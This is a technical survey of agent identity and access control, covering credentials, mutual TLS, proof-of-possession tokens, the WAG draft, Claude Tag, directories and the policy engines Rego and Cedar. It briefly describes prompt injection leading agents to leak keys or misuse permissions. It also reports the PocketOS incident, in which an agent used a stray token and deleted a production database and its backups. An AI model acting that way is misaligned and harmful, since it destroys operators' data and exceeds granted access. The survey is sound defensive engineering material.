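AIMS recommends short-lived credentials because a stolen one soon stops working. Automatic renewal also prevents the outages that occur when somebody forgets to replace an expiring certificate. An operator can end an agent's access by not renewing its credential, which Kasselman and colleagues consider an alternative to explicit revocation. But waiting for a credential to expire is slow in an emergency. Google Cloud's agent certificates last 24 hours, while the PocketOS agent deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds. An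 operator who sees an agent misbehaving has to remove its permissions or shut it down.

Retiring an agent raises other problems. Sheffer noted in the review that the draft had rules for issuing and renewing credentials but none for withdrawing them, and that investigators may need to look up an agent's identifier long after the agent is retired. On Google Cloud, deleting an agent leaves its permissions in the access rules until an administrator removes them. A replacement deployed with the same name and code gets a new identifier and does not inherit the old permissions. The old permissions therefore have no effect, but they make the rules harder to review.

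There is good evidence that issuing credentials this way works at scale for ordinary software, including short-lived programs. GitGuardian's *Workload Identity Day Zero Atlanta* describes a talk by Andrew Moore of Uber, whose team uses SPIRE for a system that can handle between hundreds of thousands and billions of checks a day. CyberArk, which hosted the event, writes in its programme that Uber is working to secure tens of millions of workloads. These figures don't measure how well the approach contains agents.

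### Static keys and the language model

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern for agent identity". Such a key is a bearer credential that doesn't verifiably identify who is using it. It also typically lasts a long time, and replacing it is laborious because the operator has to find every program that contains it.

A company can reject these keys more easily for its own systems than for outside services. Google Cloud gives agents certificates for its own services, but it also provides a vault for API keys because some outside tools accept only those. AIMS lets an agent exchange its main credential for one that an older system accepts. At the June meeting, Jeff Lombardo and Kasselman named OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, a data storage company, as services that already support workload identity federation, one form of this exchange. A company's agent can then call a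 hosted model without storing a permanent key for it.

The draft also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's own credentials or to any the agent may need for tools. The March version lacks this rule. Sheffer asked for it in a June review, arguing that the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection. If a key is in the model's input, an attacker's text may cause the model to repeat the key in a message or insert it into a web request. The ordinary code around the model should hold the key and use it for a tool call after the model has produced the request.

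In the PocketOS incident, the agent came across a token during its work and used it. Keeping the agent's own credentials out of the prompt would not have been enough, so operators also have to keep other credentials out of the files and tool results that the agent can read.

Even completely separating the model from its keys does more to prevent theft than misuse, because the surrounding code will still sign a hijacked model's requests. Bu suggests putting the keys behind a component that accepts only a limited set of requests and can refuse them on its own. That component would be an enforcement point, and its value would depend on its rules.

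### How two programs authenticate each other

On an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server presents a certificate. The browser or program connecting to it may prove its identity later, for example with a password or a token. With mutual TLS, both sides present certificates during connection setup. For example, when an agent that prepares reports needs a document from its company's file store, the two can verify each other's identity this way if each has a certificate from an authority that the other trusts.

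1. The agent opens a connection. Each side sends fresh random data and a temporary public key, from which both compute the same secret for encrypting the connection.
2. The file store sends its certificate and requests the agent's. It also uses its private key to sign a record of the messages so far.
3. The agent checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that it has not expired and that it names the file store. It then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature.
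4. The agent sends its own certificate and signs the record of the exchange with its own private key.
5. The file store makes the same checks on the agent. An attacker cannot reuse a recording of an earlier connection, because the signature covers random data that is new each time.
6. The file store reads the agent's identifier from the certificate and decides whether that agent may have the document.

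Both private keys stay with their owners, there is no shared password to leak, and no person has to approve the connection. An impostor would have to steal a private key or obtain a false certificate from a trusted authority.

OAuth 2.1 does not require mutual TLS, and the core flow of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses a bearer token. Under the June 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), clients put the word "Bearer" and the access token in a header of every web request, even within a single session. The July 2026 specification still builds on the standard for bearer tokens. A company can therefore follow the MCP rules fully and still have servers that accept a copied token from any machine.

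### Tokens that a thief cannot use

RFC 8705, a finished IETF standard, brings mutual TLS into OAuth in two places. It lets a client authenticate to the authorization server with a certificate in place of a secret. It also lets that server issue a certificate-bound access token, which contains a hash of the client's certificate:

*h* = SHA-256(certificate)

When the agent uses the token over mutual TLS, the resource server hashes the certificate from that connection and refuses the request if the result differs from *h*. The agent proves that it holds the private key when it sets up the connection, so a copy of the token and the certificate is useless without that key. A renewed certificate has a different hash, so the agent also needs a new token, but this matters little when tokens last only minutes.

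RFC 9449 defines DPoP, which works without client certificates. The token contains a hash of the client's public key. With each request, the client sends a short signed statement, called a proof, that contains the public key, the request's method and URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The resource server checks the signature and confirms that the proof matches the request, the token and the key hash in the token.

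A DPoP key shows that the sender is the same client that obtained the token. It does not show who that client is, because any program, including a malicious one, can create a key without having it certified. An agent therefore also needs a workload credential or some other way to authenticate when it requests the token.

| What the attacker has | Bearer token | Certificate-bound token | DPoP token |
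|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Works until it expires | Fails without the certificate's private key | Fails without the key that signs proofs |
| The token and a recording of one request | Works until it expires | Fails on a new connection | May work briefly for the same method and address if the server accepts a repeated proof |
| The token and the private key | Works until it expires | Works until the token or certificate expires | Works until the token expires |
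| Control of the agent through prompt injection | Works | Works | Works |

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a default protection against the use of stolen tokens. An agent's access token works only in the environment where the agent runs. A request that uses the token anywhere else fails with status code 401 and the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met". Customers can disable this protection, for instance to share a token among several agents, but Google strongly discourages turning it off.

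The OAuth mechanisms also do not yet fit everywhere. The IETF's *Additional Hashes for OAuth PoP and PKCE* (2026) explains that certificate-bound tokens and DPoP both require SHA-256, which a US government security policy prohibits in favour of longer hashes. The draft would add SHA-512 versions. DPoP relies on web requests, so Ambekar's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (2026) proposes a format that would also work over other channels, including message queues and MCP.

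### Proxies, proof tokens and replay

Mutual TLS authenticates the two ends of one connection, but a request often travels over several. A company may place a proxy or gateway in front of the file store to distribute or inspect traffic. The agent's encrypted connection ends there, and the gateway opens another to the file store using its own certificate. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the original caller is invisible beyond the first point where TLS ends. The gateway could add the agent's name to the request, but then the file store would have to trust the gateway to report it correctly.

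Kasselman and colleagues recommend authenticating the request itself in these cases. The agent sends its WIT, which contains its identifier and public key, and a WIMSE proof token it has just signed with the private key. The proof token contains the intended audience, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the WIT. It can also include hashes of other tokens, which stops an attacker from combining one agent's proof with another agent's permissions. The gateway passes both tokens along, and the file store verifies them without relying on the connection.

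HTTP message signatures cover more of the request. The agent uses the same private key to sign the method, the path, a hash of the body and the WIT. If someone at the gateway changes a payment from 50 dollars to 5,000, the signature no longer matches. Legitimate changes also break the signature, so a gateway that rewrites paths or translates between protocols needs special handling.

Kasselman and colleagues warn that the request target an agent signs usually contains only the path and query, so the host name is unprotected unless the agent signs it separately. If it doesn't, a signed instruction to delete a report could be valid on both a test server and a production server if both accept that agent.

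Both methods leave a risk of replay, because nothing ties the proof to a particular connection. An attacker who captures a complete signed request cannot change the signed parts but may be able to send it again. Repeating a payment could do far more harm than repeating a request to read a document. Short expiry times and audience checks limit when and where a captured request will work. To prevent replay entirely, the file store has to record each proof's unique number until the proof expires and reject any repeat. If the file store runs on many machines, they need to share this record, or the attacker can send the copy to a different machine.

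Google Cloud combines the two approaches, with its agents using mutual TLS to reach the company's gateway and DPoP for interactions beyond it. The WIMSE alternatives are less mature. In April 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page still listed the documents on identifiers, credentials, proof tokens and message signatures as drafts. The argument for reusing proven standards is therefore stronger for certificates, mutual TLS and OAuth than for the parts meant to carry an agent's identity through a gateway.

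### What a valid certificate leaves open

The main objection to this view is that authenticating a process gives no information about what it will do next, a limit that Otsuka and colleagues see in all current mechanisms. An authenticated agent can still go wrong, for example because of prompt injection, because the model invents a tool call that nobody wanted, or because a new version of the model behaves differently from the last.

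The checks before provisioning answer part of the objection. If the system prompt is inside the container image, altering it changes the image's hash, and SPIRE can refuse to issue the next credential. If the agent downloads its prompt at startup, altering the prompt doesn't change the hash. Kasselman and colleagues list configuration among the evidence an issuer may examine, so an operator could check a downloaded prompt too. But a check at startup can't cover what the agent reads later, such as an email.

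The broader reply is that authentication is only the basis for later decisions. A service cannot apply a rule about one agent if it cannot distinguish that agent from others. Kasselman told the June meeting that the group had to solve identity before it could reason about authorization, and Gilman describes authorization as outside SPIFFE's scope.

This reply is sound, but it amounts to accepting the objection. Workload credentials make it harder to steal an agent's identity and easier to restrict a particular agent, but the layers above have to stop a hijacked agent from using the permissions it already has. AIMS specifies little about those layers' rules because it leaves the policy model to each deployment. Sheffer objected in a review that agents working across organizations may need a common policy format.

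The draft's security analysis is also thin. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that the security section of the first version read "TODO Security". In version 03, that section mostly refers readers to the security sections of other standards. Those standards cover ordinary clients and workloads well, but the draft does not analyse how their weaknesses combine in software that acts on text from strangers.

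### Documented deployments

Google Cloud has built much of this design into a product. Each agent receives its own SPIFFE identifier and certificate, and administrators grant permissions to that identifier. By default, workloads do not share an agent identity, and developers cannot create permanent keys for it. When used with Google's gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the product encrypts users' credentials and decrypts them only at the gateway, so the agent never has them in readable form. This is close to what AIMS requires for the model.

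An agent with its own identity can still have broad permissions. Google's instructions include commands that grant a role to every agent in a project or an entire organization. Google suggests this for basic needs such as logging and advises granting access to sensitive data agent by agent, but the software will accept broad grants for that too. The documentation is first-hand evidence that the design works as a product, but it has no figures on how many customers use it or whether they have had fewer incidents.

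Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a similar combination of SPIFFE and OAuth token exchange, but as work in progress that is not part of a supported product.

Otsuka and colleagues say that Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, runs the full combination of SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth in production. They rely on GitGuardian's report of a conference talk by Block's Brett Caley. Block's *Who's Asking?* describes a related system first-hand. It confirms that Block uses workload identity to identify the software that acts for a user, but it does not mention SPIFFE, WIMSE or mutual TLS.

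Block's engineers found that a workload identity was not enough when many employees shared one agent. The agent's own account would need every permission that any of those employees might require, which invites the leaks between users that South warned of. Impersonating each employee would instead hide the software from the services it calls. For work that outlasts a single request, Block therefore exchanges the user's token for one that names both the user and the software. A service then computes what the agent may do:

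effective permissions = user's current permissions ∩ permissions the user delegated to this software

An engineer might have permission to read build records, draft changes and deploy to production, but delegate only the first two to an incident-response tool. The tool then cannot deploy. If the engineer later loses permission to draft changes, the tool loses it too, even though the consent record still lists it. Workload identity identifies the tool, but the tool's permissions depend on what the engineer has delegated and is still allowed to do.

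### Agents that run on someone else's machines

Google and Block control the platforms these agents run on, so they can inspect the software and issue the credentials. Yaroslav Rosomakho, another of the draft's authors, told the June meeting that an agent on an employee's laptop might need a different check, made through the company's device management software. Justin Richer, who chairs the group, asked what it means for an agent to "look like a workload", because the method should not be used where it does not fit.

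The hardest of these cases, according to Sheffer's review, is an agent that a company rents from a vendor. Workload identity suits programs that a company builds and runs itself, but the company may be unable to inspect a rented agent, give it a credential or control when that credential ends. The vendor can do all of this, but the company's services then have to trust the vendor's statement about which agent is calling. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer.

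## Giving each hosted agent its own account

On an agent platform, a company's employees create agents that run on the platform operator's machines. Carleton published the first version of the Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) on 3 August 2026 with such platforms in mind. A customer may have one agent for each chat channel, code repository or pipeline (an automated series of software jobs), and each agent may last for weeks or months. The employee who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to set up credentials at the services it will use, so in practice nobody sets them up. All the customer's agents then share one credential, as the surveys of shared keys would suggest, and a service cannot identify which agent took an action.

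Anthropic's Claude Tag, which adds the company's Claude model to channels in the workplace chat app Slack, has an older connection method that works this way. Anthropic tells administrators who are connecting it to the monitoring service Datadog to create two keys under one service account and limit that account to read-only roles. It also warns administrators not to use their personal logins for such connections. Any member of a connected channel can use Claude to access whatever the account can access.

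### One trusted issuer for many agents

With WAG, an administrator approves the platform once and does not have to approve each agent. The August draft describes the following procedure.

1. The administrator adds one entry to a list at the service's authorization server. The entry names the issuer, the part of the platform that signs statements about this customer's agents. The server downloads the issuer's public keys from a published address, so the two sides never exchange a secret.
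2. An employee creates an agent. The platform gives it a permanent identifier and does not have to notify the service.
3. When the agent needs the service, the platform signs a short-lived JWT called an assertion, which names the agent and lists some of its properties.
4. The agent sends the assertion to the authorization server and names the service it wants to use. In the simplest version, it sends no client ID or client secret.
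5. The server checks the assertion against the issuer's public key. It must not reject an agent for being new, as long as the issuer is on the list.
6. The server applies its own rules and returns an ordinary access token.

The access token has the same format as before, so a service that already uses OAuth only has to change how its authorization server handles token requests. Carleton wanted adoption to be easy for such services.

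The draft's example is a "Support Triage Agent" that belongs to a customer called Acme. Its assertion contains these fields, among others:

| Field | Value in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Acme's own issuer on the platform | Shows which customer the agent belongs to |
| Subject | An identifier ending in 7f3d9a2e | Identifies this agent permanently |
| Name | Support Triage Agent | Helps people recognise the agent |
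| Namespace | acme/support | Can determine permissions |
| Groups | support-eng | Can determine permissions |
| Roles | responder | Can determine permissions |
| Context | A channel number | Shows where the agent works |

An agent's name has no effect on its permissions because an employee can change the name. The agent's identifier stays the same when the name changes, and the platform never reassigns it to another agent. A service can apply a rule to one agent by matching the agent's complete identifier, but it may not infer permissions from part of an identifier.

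Most rules should instead depend on the agent's properties. The service's administrator keeps a table that translates those properties into permissions, and a property missing from the table grants nothing. The August version has only a placeholder for an example table. A help desk might, for instance, let any agent in acme/support with the responder role answer tickets but not issue refunds. If Acme then created a second agent with the same properties, that agent could answer tickets immediately.

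This convenience shifts some control to the platform. An employee who can add an agent to the support-eng group can in effect give it access to the help desk, even without an administrator account there. The service also depends on the platform keeping its own signing key safe, because anyone who stole it could invent agents with any role the service recognises. Before approving an issuer, an administrator needs to know who can create agents on the platform and who sets their properties.

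### What happens when an agent retires

The example assertion has an issue time of 1785271680 and an expiry time of 1785271980, both in seconds, so it lasts 300 seconds. Suppose the platform retires the agent just after signing the assertion. The authorization server doesn't know this and will accept the assertion for another five minutes. The draft sets no lifetime for the access token. If it lasts ten minutes, the longest possible access after retirement is:

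300 seconds + 600 seconds = 900 seconds = 15 minutes

Access lasts that long only if someone still holds the assertion and redeems it just before it expires. The holder could be a process the platform failed to stop, or a thief with a copy. The draft forbids refresh tokens, so the holder cannot extend access beyond the 15 minutes without a new assertion. A static key, by contrast, usually works until someone cancels it.

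The platform could shorten the delay by telling the service when an agent is retired, but the August version leaves such signals unresolved. It also leaves proof of possession unresolved, so the assertion is a bearer credential, which anyone with a copy can use. Carleton lists two possible remedies. One is to issue sender-constrained access tokens, but a thief who copied the assertion first could request an access token tied to their own key. The other is for the platform to vouch for a key held by the running agent, which would sign its token request with that key. This protects the assertion too, but only works on platforms that give each running agent a key.

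The third gap is access on a user's behalf, which the draft deliberately excludes. A WAG agent acts for itself, with its own permissions. Carleton expects later documents to combine WAG with delegation tokens, with the agent as the actor. Companies that want employees to reach tools under their own identities can use a separate MCP extension, which Carleton (2026) announced in June in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*.

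Without delegation, information can still leak between users, as South warned. A separate account for each channel limits these leaks to the people in that channel, which is better than one account for the whole company. But the administrator still has to make sure everyone in the channel is allowed to see what the agent can see.

### A working version in Slack

Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* documentation (about September 2026) describes much the same exchange for Claude Tag, but does not use the name WAG. Claude has a separate identity in each Slack channel. When it needs one of the company's systems, a component called Agent Proxy obtains a signed identity token, exchanges it if necessary, and attaches the resulting credential to Claude's request. Neither the model nor its isolated environment ever receives the token, as AIMS requires. These connections do not work in direct messages,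 where Claude uses the individual's own account.

The company can accept the token in four ways. The company's gateway can check the token and forward the request with the company's own credentials. Amazon's and Google's clouds can each exchange the token for a temporary credential of their own. The company's authorization server can exchange the original token for an access token, which is the option closest to WAG.

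Anthropic's design differs from the August draft in how it assigns issuers. Carleton requires a platform to use a separate issuer for each customer, so that approving an issuer means approving one customer's agents. Anthropic uses one issuer for all Claude Tag customers. A token from another company can therefore have a valid signature, the right issuer and even the right audience. To keep that company's agents out, the receiving system must also check the organization ID inside the token.

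Carleton required separate issuers because a shared one makes every authorization server responsible for telling customers apart. According to Anthropic's *Connect an authorization server*, the company's console can test whether a gateway rejects another organization's tokens, but it has no such test for an authorization server. The administrator has to tick a box confirming that the server makes the check. If the administrator is wrong, the server could issue tokens to another organization's agents.

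The documentation recommends, where possible, accepting only the exact identifiers of the company's own agents. This is the safest option but takes the most work. The console does not display the identifiers, so the server has to read them from the tokens it receives. If somebody deletes a Slack channel and recreates it, the agent there gets a new identifier and the administrator must update the list. WAG was supposed to remove this kind of work for each agent. The easier option is to accept every agent in the organization, including agents in channels that do not exist yet.

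Permissions raise a similar difficulty. The August draft would let a service write one rule for all agents with the responder role. Anthropic's guide tells servers to ignore additional fields they do not recognise, and suggests that they could use an agent's identifier to decide its permissions. A company that does so can give two channels different permissions, but it needs to know which identifier belongs to each.

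Anthropic's identity tokens last ten minutes, twice as long as the assertion in the draft's example. The company's authorization server decides how long the access token lasts, and Claude stores and reuses access tokens valid for five minutes to a day. With a one-day token, the same worst-case calculation gives 24 hours and 10 minutes.

In normal operation, access ends much sooner. When an administrator removes an authorization server from the console, Claude stops using it within about a minute and the proxy discards the stored access token. The server would still accept a copy of that token until it expired, so the longer figure matters mainly if a token has leaked or the proxy has failed. An administrator can reduce the risk by issuing access tokens that last minutes, but this requires more frequent exchanges.

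### Adoption in December 2026

The latest version of WAG, 02, is dated 2 November 2026. Carleton is now the editor, with co-authors from OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity. It now covers any workload on a platform, with AI agents as the main example. The authorization server still decides what each workload may do, and access on a user's behalf remains out of scope.

Anthropic described WAG as an open standard in its announcement of 8 December. The specification is open, but it is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. The November version still carries a note that it does not describe "a shipped or committed design", although Anthropic began offering WAG to customers about five weeks later. Companies that adopt WAG now may have to change their software when the draft changes.

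Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* that the feature is in public beta for Claude Tag and in private beta for Claude Managed Agents, which companies use to build their own agents. Claude Tag administrators can choose which Slack channels may connect to a service. Managed Agents issues the signed statements from a credential vault, so its agents can reach MCP servers without stored API keys.

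Datadog and the product analytics company PostHog accept WAG at their MCP servers. Datadog's customers can use it instead of the two keys under a shared service account. The healthcare company CVS Health uses WAG to connect agents built on Managed Agents to its internal MCP servers, and its teams can build an agent without waiting for an administrator to configure access. Defakto has added WAG to its identity platform, and Okta is developing an integration.

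Adoption has been quick for a four-month-old proposal, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and several of the adopters helped write the draft. Datadog, PostHog and CVS Health are better evidence of outside demand because none of them has an author on the draft. Anthropic's claim that a company can revoke one agent's access without affecting others follows from the design. The published account doesn't include the number of agents using WAG, how quickly revocation works in practice, or whether adopters have had fewer incidents.

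Other vendors have solved the same problem differently. In July 2026, the chairs of the IETF working group on workload identity described a common situation in which a program has a signed JWT and needs an access token. Some vendors use the same grant type as WAG, others use OAuth token exchange, and others use proprietary interfaces they have built. The chairs asked whether the group should work on the problem.

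Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found so many methods in the wider field that it needs a guide. Two unrelated proposals for agent authorization are both called AAuth. One comes from Dick Hardt, who co-wrote OAuth 2.1, and now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A service that accepts agents from many platforms may have to support several methods for some time.

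### Agents in the company directory

WAG lets a service recognise a new agent, but it does not give the customer a list of all its agents and who is responsible for each. Companies already keep this information about employees in a directory, usually as part of their identity provider. Some directories now have entries for agents too.

Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID in preview in 2025. It adds agents to the directory that many companies use for employee logins. Each agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials and uses them to obtain tokens for its agents, so the agents have no passwords or keys of their own. An agent has a sponsor, who answers for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it, and may also have owners, who handle its technical settings. If an administrator disables an agent's entry, Entra stops issuing tokens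 for it.

The blueprint saves administrators from managing a secret for every agent, but someone who steals its credentials can obtain tokens for any of the agents created from it. The sponsor fills a gap in WAG, whose example assertion has no field for a responsible person.

WSO2 likewise gives each agent a separate identity in its Agent ID product. Its tutorial covers self-hosted agents that need to call Claude. The administrator sets up an application in WSO2's identity server to issue JWTs intended for Anthropic's API, then registers the server with Anthropic as a trusted issuer. WSO2 explains that Anthropic can then check the JWTs' signatures with the server's public keys, so the two systems need no shared secret.

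In WSO2's example, the customer's directory vouches for the customer's agents to Anthropic, whereas with WAG the platform vouches for its agents to the customer's services. A directory can also sit between the platforms and the service. Pogorelec describes an MCP server that trusts one identity provider, which accepts agents from several platforms. The server's administrator then has one issuer to approve, and the company has one place to disable an agent.

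### Creating and removing accounts with SCIM

A directory entry does not by itself create an account at every service the agent uses. Many companies automate this step for employees with SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for creating, changing and removing accounts. When an employee joins, the identity provider sends each service a web request with the person's name, email address and other details, and the service creates an account. When the employee leaves, the provider sends another request to deactivate or delete the account.

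An IETF proposal would extend SCIM to agents. The August version of WAG lets a platform use this extension to copy its agents into the directory of a company's identity provider, so that the company can keep an inventory of them and manage their retirement. The draft forbids making this step a condition of creating an agent. The platform can add an agent to the directory as late as the agent's first token request, so that employees never have to wait for the directory.

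SCIM could supply the retirement message that WAG lacks. The identity provider would notify the service that an agent had been retired, and the authorization server would refuse the agent's next assertion. It is safer to mark the agent as inactive and keep its identifier than to delete its record. WAG requires the server to accept identifiers it has no record of, so if the record were deleted, the server would treat the retired agent as a new one while its last assertion was still valid. Because the platform never reuses identifiers, the server can block the retired agent's identifier permanently without affecting a later agent.

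Deactivating an agent's account does not necessarily cancel an access token the agent already holds. To cut off access immediately, the service would have to check the agent's status on each request.

### NIST's questions

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on these problems. It proposed a project to show how companies could identify software and AI agents and control their access. Like AIMS, the paper started from standards that companies already use, and its candidates included OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM and MCP.

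In the paper, NIST asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how a company should issue, replace and revoke the agent's keys. It also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how an agent should show that it is acting for a person, and how to keep records of what the agent did. NIST received more than 600 responses.

NIST restricted the project to agents that enterprises use in their own operations, excluding unknown agents from the public internet. This makes the problem easier, because an enterprise can decide which platforms to trust and can require an entry in its directory. WAG similarly requires an administrator to approve an issuer before any of its agents can connect. Neither the NIST project nor WAG addresses South's harder case, in which the agent and the service have no prior relationship.

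NIST also asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its current task. WAG uses a fixed identifier, which lets a service recognise the same agent for months. The agent's permissions can also last for months, unless the service's rules take the agent's current task into account.

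## The view that a policy engine should check every action

If an agent has its own account, a service can recognise it for months, but the service still has to decide how to handle each request. On the third view, software outside the language model should check every tool call against written rules. These rules can use the permissions in the token and details of the call, such as the amount, recipient or time of day.

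*Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for per-action checks with the example of a person who asks an agent to find and buy a laptop. The agent may compare products, look for coupons, fill a cart, choose a delivery method and pay. Nobody can list the steps in advance, because they depend on what the agent finds. Broad scopes would let the agent buy almost anything in the shop, while narrow ones would make its calls keep failing and interrupt the task. A shop could define a separate scope for every spending limit, but the list would soon become unmanageable.

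The check also has to work when the model goes wrong. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's ordinary code as trusted and its language model as untrusted. A policy engine reads named fields with definite values, so an email that tells the agent to ignore its spending limit has no effect on the engine. The email may still lead the agent to do something unwanted that the rules allow, such as adding a 40-dollar item when the limit is 50 dollars.

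### From a tool call to a logged decision

Suppose an agent asks an online shop to put an item in the user's cart. In the Rego draft by Liu and colleagues, the shop's own server acts as the enforcement point. Other designs put a gateway in front of the server, but the sequence is much the same.

1. The agent's code sends the request with its access token. The enforcement point intercepts it before anything changes in the cart.
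2. The enforcement point validates the token. It then builds a structured description of the request, with fields for the user, the agent, the action and the item.
3. It sends this description to the policy engine and asks whether the rules allow the request.
4. The engine evaluates the rules and returns a decision. It has no access to the cart.
5. The enforcement point lets an allowed request through. It refuses with status code 403 (forbidden) if the engine's answer is no, or if the engine returns no answer. If it cannot reach the engine, it returns status code 500 (server error), and the cart stays as it was.
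6. The shop logs the time, the decision, the policy's identifier, and a hash or summary of the fields that the engine examined.

Refusing actions when the engine is down is the safe choice, but an outage then stops every agent that depends on the engine. The choice between a hash and a summary also matters, because an investigator can use a hash to confirm a suspected request but not to recover an unknown one.

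In the PocketOS incident, a rule against database deletions in the agent's own software might not have covered a request made with a stray token, but the same rule at the hosting provider's interface would have applied whichever token the agent used.

### Open Policy Agent and Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. It is a general tool, and companies also use it to check configuration files and cloud infrastructure. It takes its input as JSON, a text format of named fields that most web services use. A request to add a 40-dollar item might look like this:

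```json
{"action": "add_to_cart", "amount": 40}
```

Administrators write the rules in a language called Rego. A rule has a name and a list of conditions, and it is true if all the conditions hold. Several rules can share a name, and only one of them has to be true for the name to be true. For example, one rule named `allow` could cover carts and another could cover searches.

If a rule's conditions do not hold, the rule has no value, rather than being false. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* calls this undefined. Any comparison with an undefined value is also undefined, even a test that two things are different. If a rule calls a function to decode a malformed token, the resulting error also normally produces an undefined value and the evaluation continues, but an operator can switch on a strict mode that stops it.

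An enforcement point needs a yes or a no, not an undefined result, so Rego has a `default` keyword that supplies a value when no rule with a given name produces one. *Rego Keyword*, from Styra, the company that first developed OPA, recommends a default of false for access control, so that a request with a missing field is refused. The Rego draft by Liu and colleagues also recommends this default but does not have authorization servers enforce it.

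A company with many services usually runs many copies of Open Policy Agent (OPA). The project's *OPA Management APIs and Architecture* recommends placing one beside each service that needs policy decisions. Each copy keeps its policies and data in memory, so it can evaluate a request without contacting another machine.

The copies get their rules in packages called bundles. According to Open Policy Agent's *Management APIs*, OPA can download bundles periodically from a web server and start enforcing them without a restart. An administrator can change a rule in one place, but a copy keeps applying the old rule until it downloads the new bundle. In an emergency, that delay matters as much as the lifetime of a token.

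Each copy can also send decision logs to a central service. These let a security team see, for instance, that one agent was refused forty times in an hour. OPA defines the interfaces for bundles and logs but does not include the central service, so a company has to build or buy one.

### Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language that Amazon developed for access decisions. Every request has four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to. The context holds everything else, such as an amount or a time. A rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`, states which principals, actions and resources it covers, and can add conditions.

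Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, use a music-sharing app as an example. The producer may download any track, but nobody may download a track that is under embargo. In Cedar, the first sentence becomes a permit and the second a forbid. When the producer asks for an embargoed track, both rules match and Cedar refuses the request. In general:

request allowed = (at least one permit applies) and (no forbid applies)

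Cedar refuses a request by default if no rule applies. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a new `forbid` rule can only take access away. A security team can therefore add "no agent may delete a production database" without reading every `permit` rule that other teams have written. In Rego, a rule named `deny` has no special force, so the author has to state in the `allow` rule that a denial blocks it.

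A validator can check Cedar's rules before anyone uses them. The application's developers write a schema that lists the kinds of principal and resource, the actions, and the fields each has. The validator compares every rule with the schema. If an author misspells `amount`, the validator reports that no such field exists.

A second tool, the symbolic compiler, translates rules into logical formulas and reasons about all possible requests at once. Ordinary testing covers only the requests that somebody thought to try. Let *P*₅₀ be a policy that allows cart additions up to 50 dollars and *P*₅₀₀ the same policy with a limit of 500. Write *S*(*P*) for the set of requests that a policy allows. The compiler can establish that

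*S*(*P*₅₀) ⊆ *S*(*P*₅₀₀)

so moving from the higher limit to the lower one grants nobody anything new. If an administrator proposes the opposite change, the inclusion fails, and the compiler returns a counterexample, such as a request for 60 dollars. A company could run this check on every edit and require a second person's approval whenever an edit widens access.

The tools compare rules with a schema or with other rules, so a person has to make sure the rules mean what was intended. Vatsa and colleagues show how a person can get this wrong in the music app. Suppose the schema gives each user a role, and a rule lets anyone with the role "band member" download an album. The rule is valid, but it admits members of every band, not only the one that made the album. No later check can detect the mistake, because the schema cannot express the difference.

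### One rule in both languages

The framework draft by Liu and colleagues gives an example of a rule in words: allow `add_to_cart` if the amount is at most 50. In the Rego syntax of their other draft, with the recommended default, it becomes:

```rego
package agent

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "add_to_cart"
  input.amount <= 50
}
```

The Cedar version puts the action in the rule's first part and the amount in a condition:

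```cedar
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"add_to_cart",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 50 };
```

The Cedar rule covers any principal and any resource because the original sentence names neither. It is also written for whole-dollar amounts. For amounts with cents, Cedar has a decimal type, which *Cedar Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Cecchetti, 2024) uses for a bank transfer of 123.50 euros.

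Both engines allow a request of 40. In Rego, both conditions hold, so `allow` is true. In Cedar, the permit applies and there is no forbid. Both engines refuse a request of 60, because the second Rego condition fails, leaving `allow` at its default of false, and no Cedar permit applies.

A request with no amount is also denied, but for a different reason. In Rego, `input.amount` is undefined, which makes the comparison undefined, so the result is again the default, false. In Cedar, reading a missing field is an error. Cedar skips the rule that caused the error, so no rule permits the request.

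| Amount | Rego with the default | Rego without the default | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | True: allow | True: allow | Permit applies: allow |
| 60 | False: refuse | Undefined | No permit applies: refuse |
| Missing | False: refuse | Undefined | Cedar skips the rule: refuse |

Without the default, Rego returns the same undefined result for an amount of 60 as for a missing amount. An enforcement point that refuses only on an explicit false would let both requests through. The Rego draft prevents this by requiring the service to treat an undefined result as a refusal.

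The same limit is riskier as a prohibition. Suppose the shop allows all cart additions except those forbidden by a rule against amounts above 50. If the amount is missing, the Rego rule is undefined and blocks nothing. The equivalent Cedar forbid policy raises an error and is skipped, so the request succeeds in both languages. Policy authors can prevent this by writing limits as conditions on a permission, or by first testing that the field exists. Cedar's tools can also find the problem in advance, and the AUTOCEDAR system verifies that a finished policy never raises an error.

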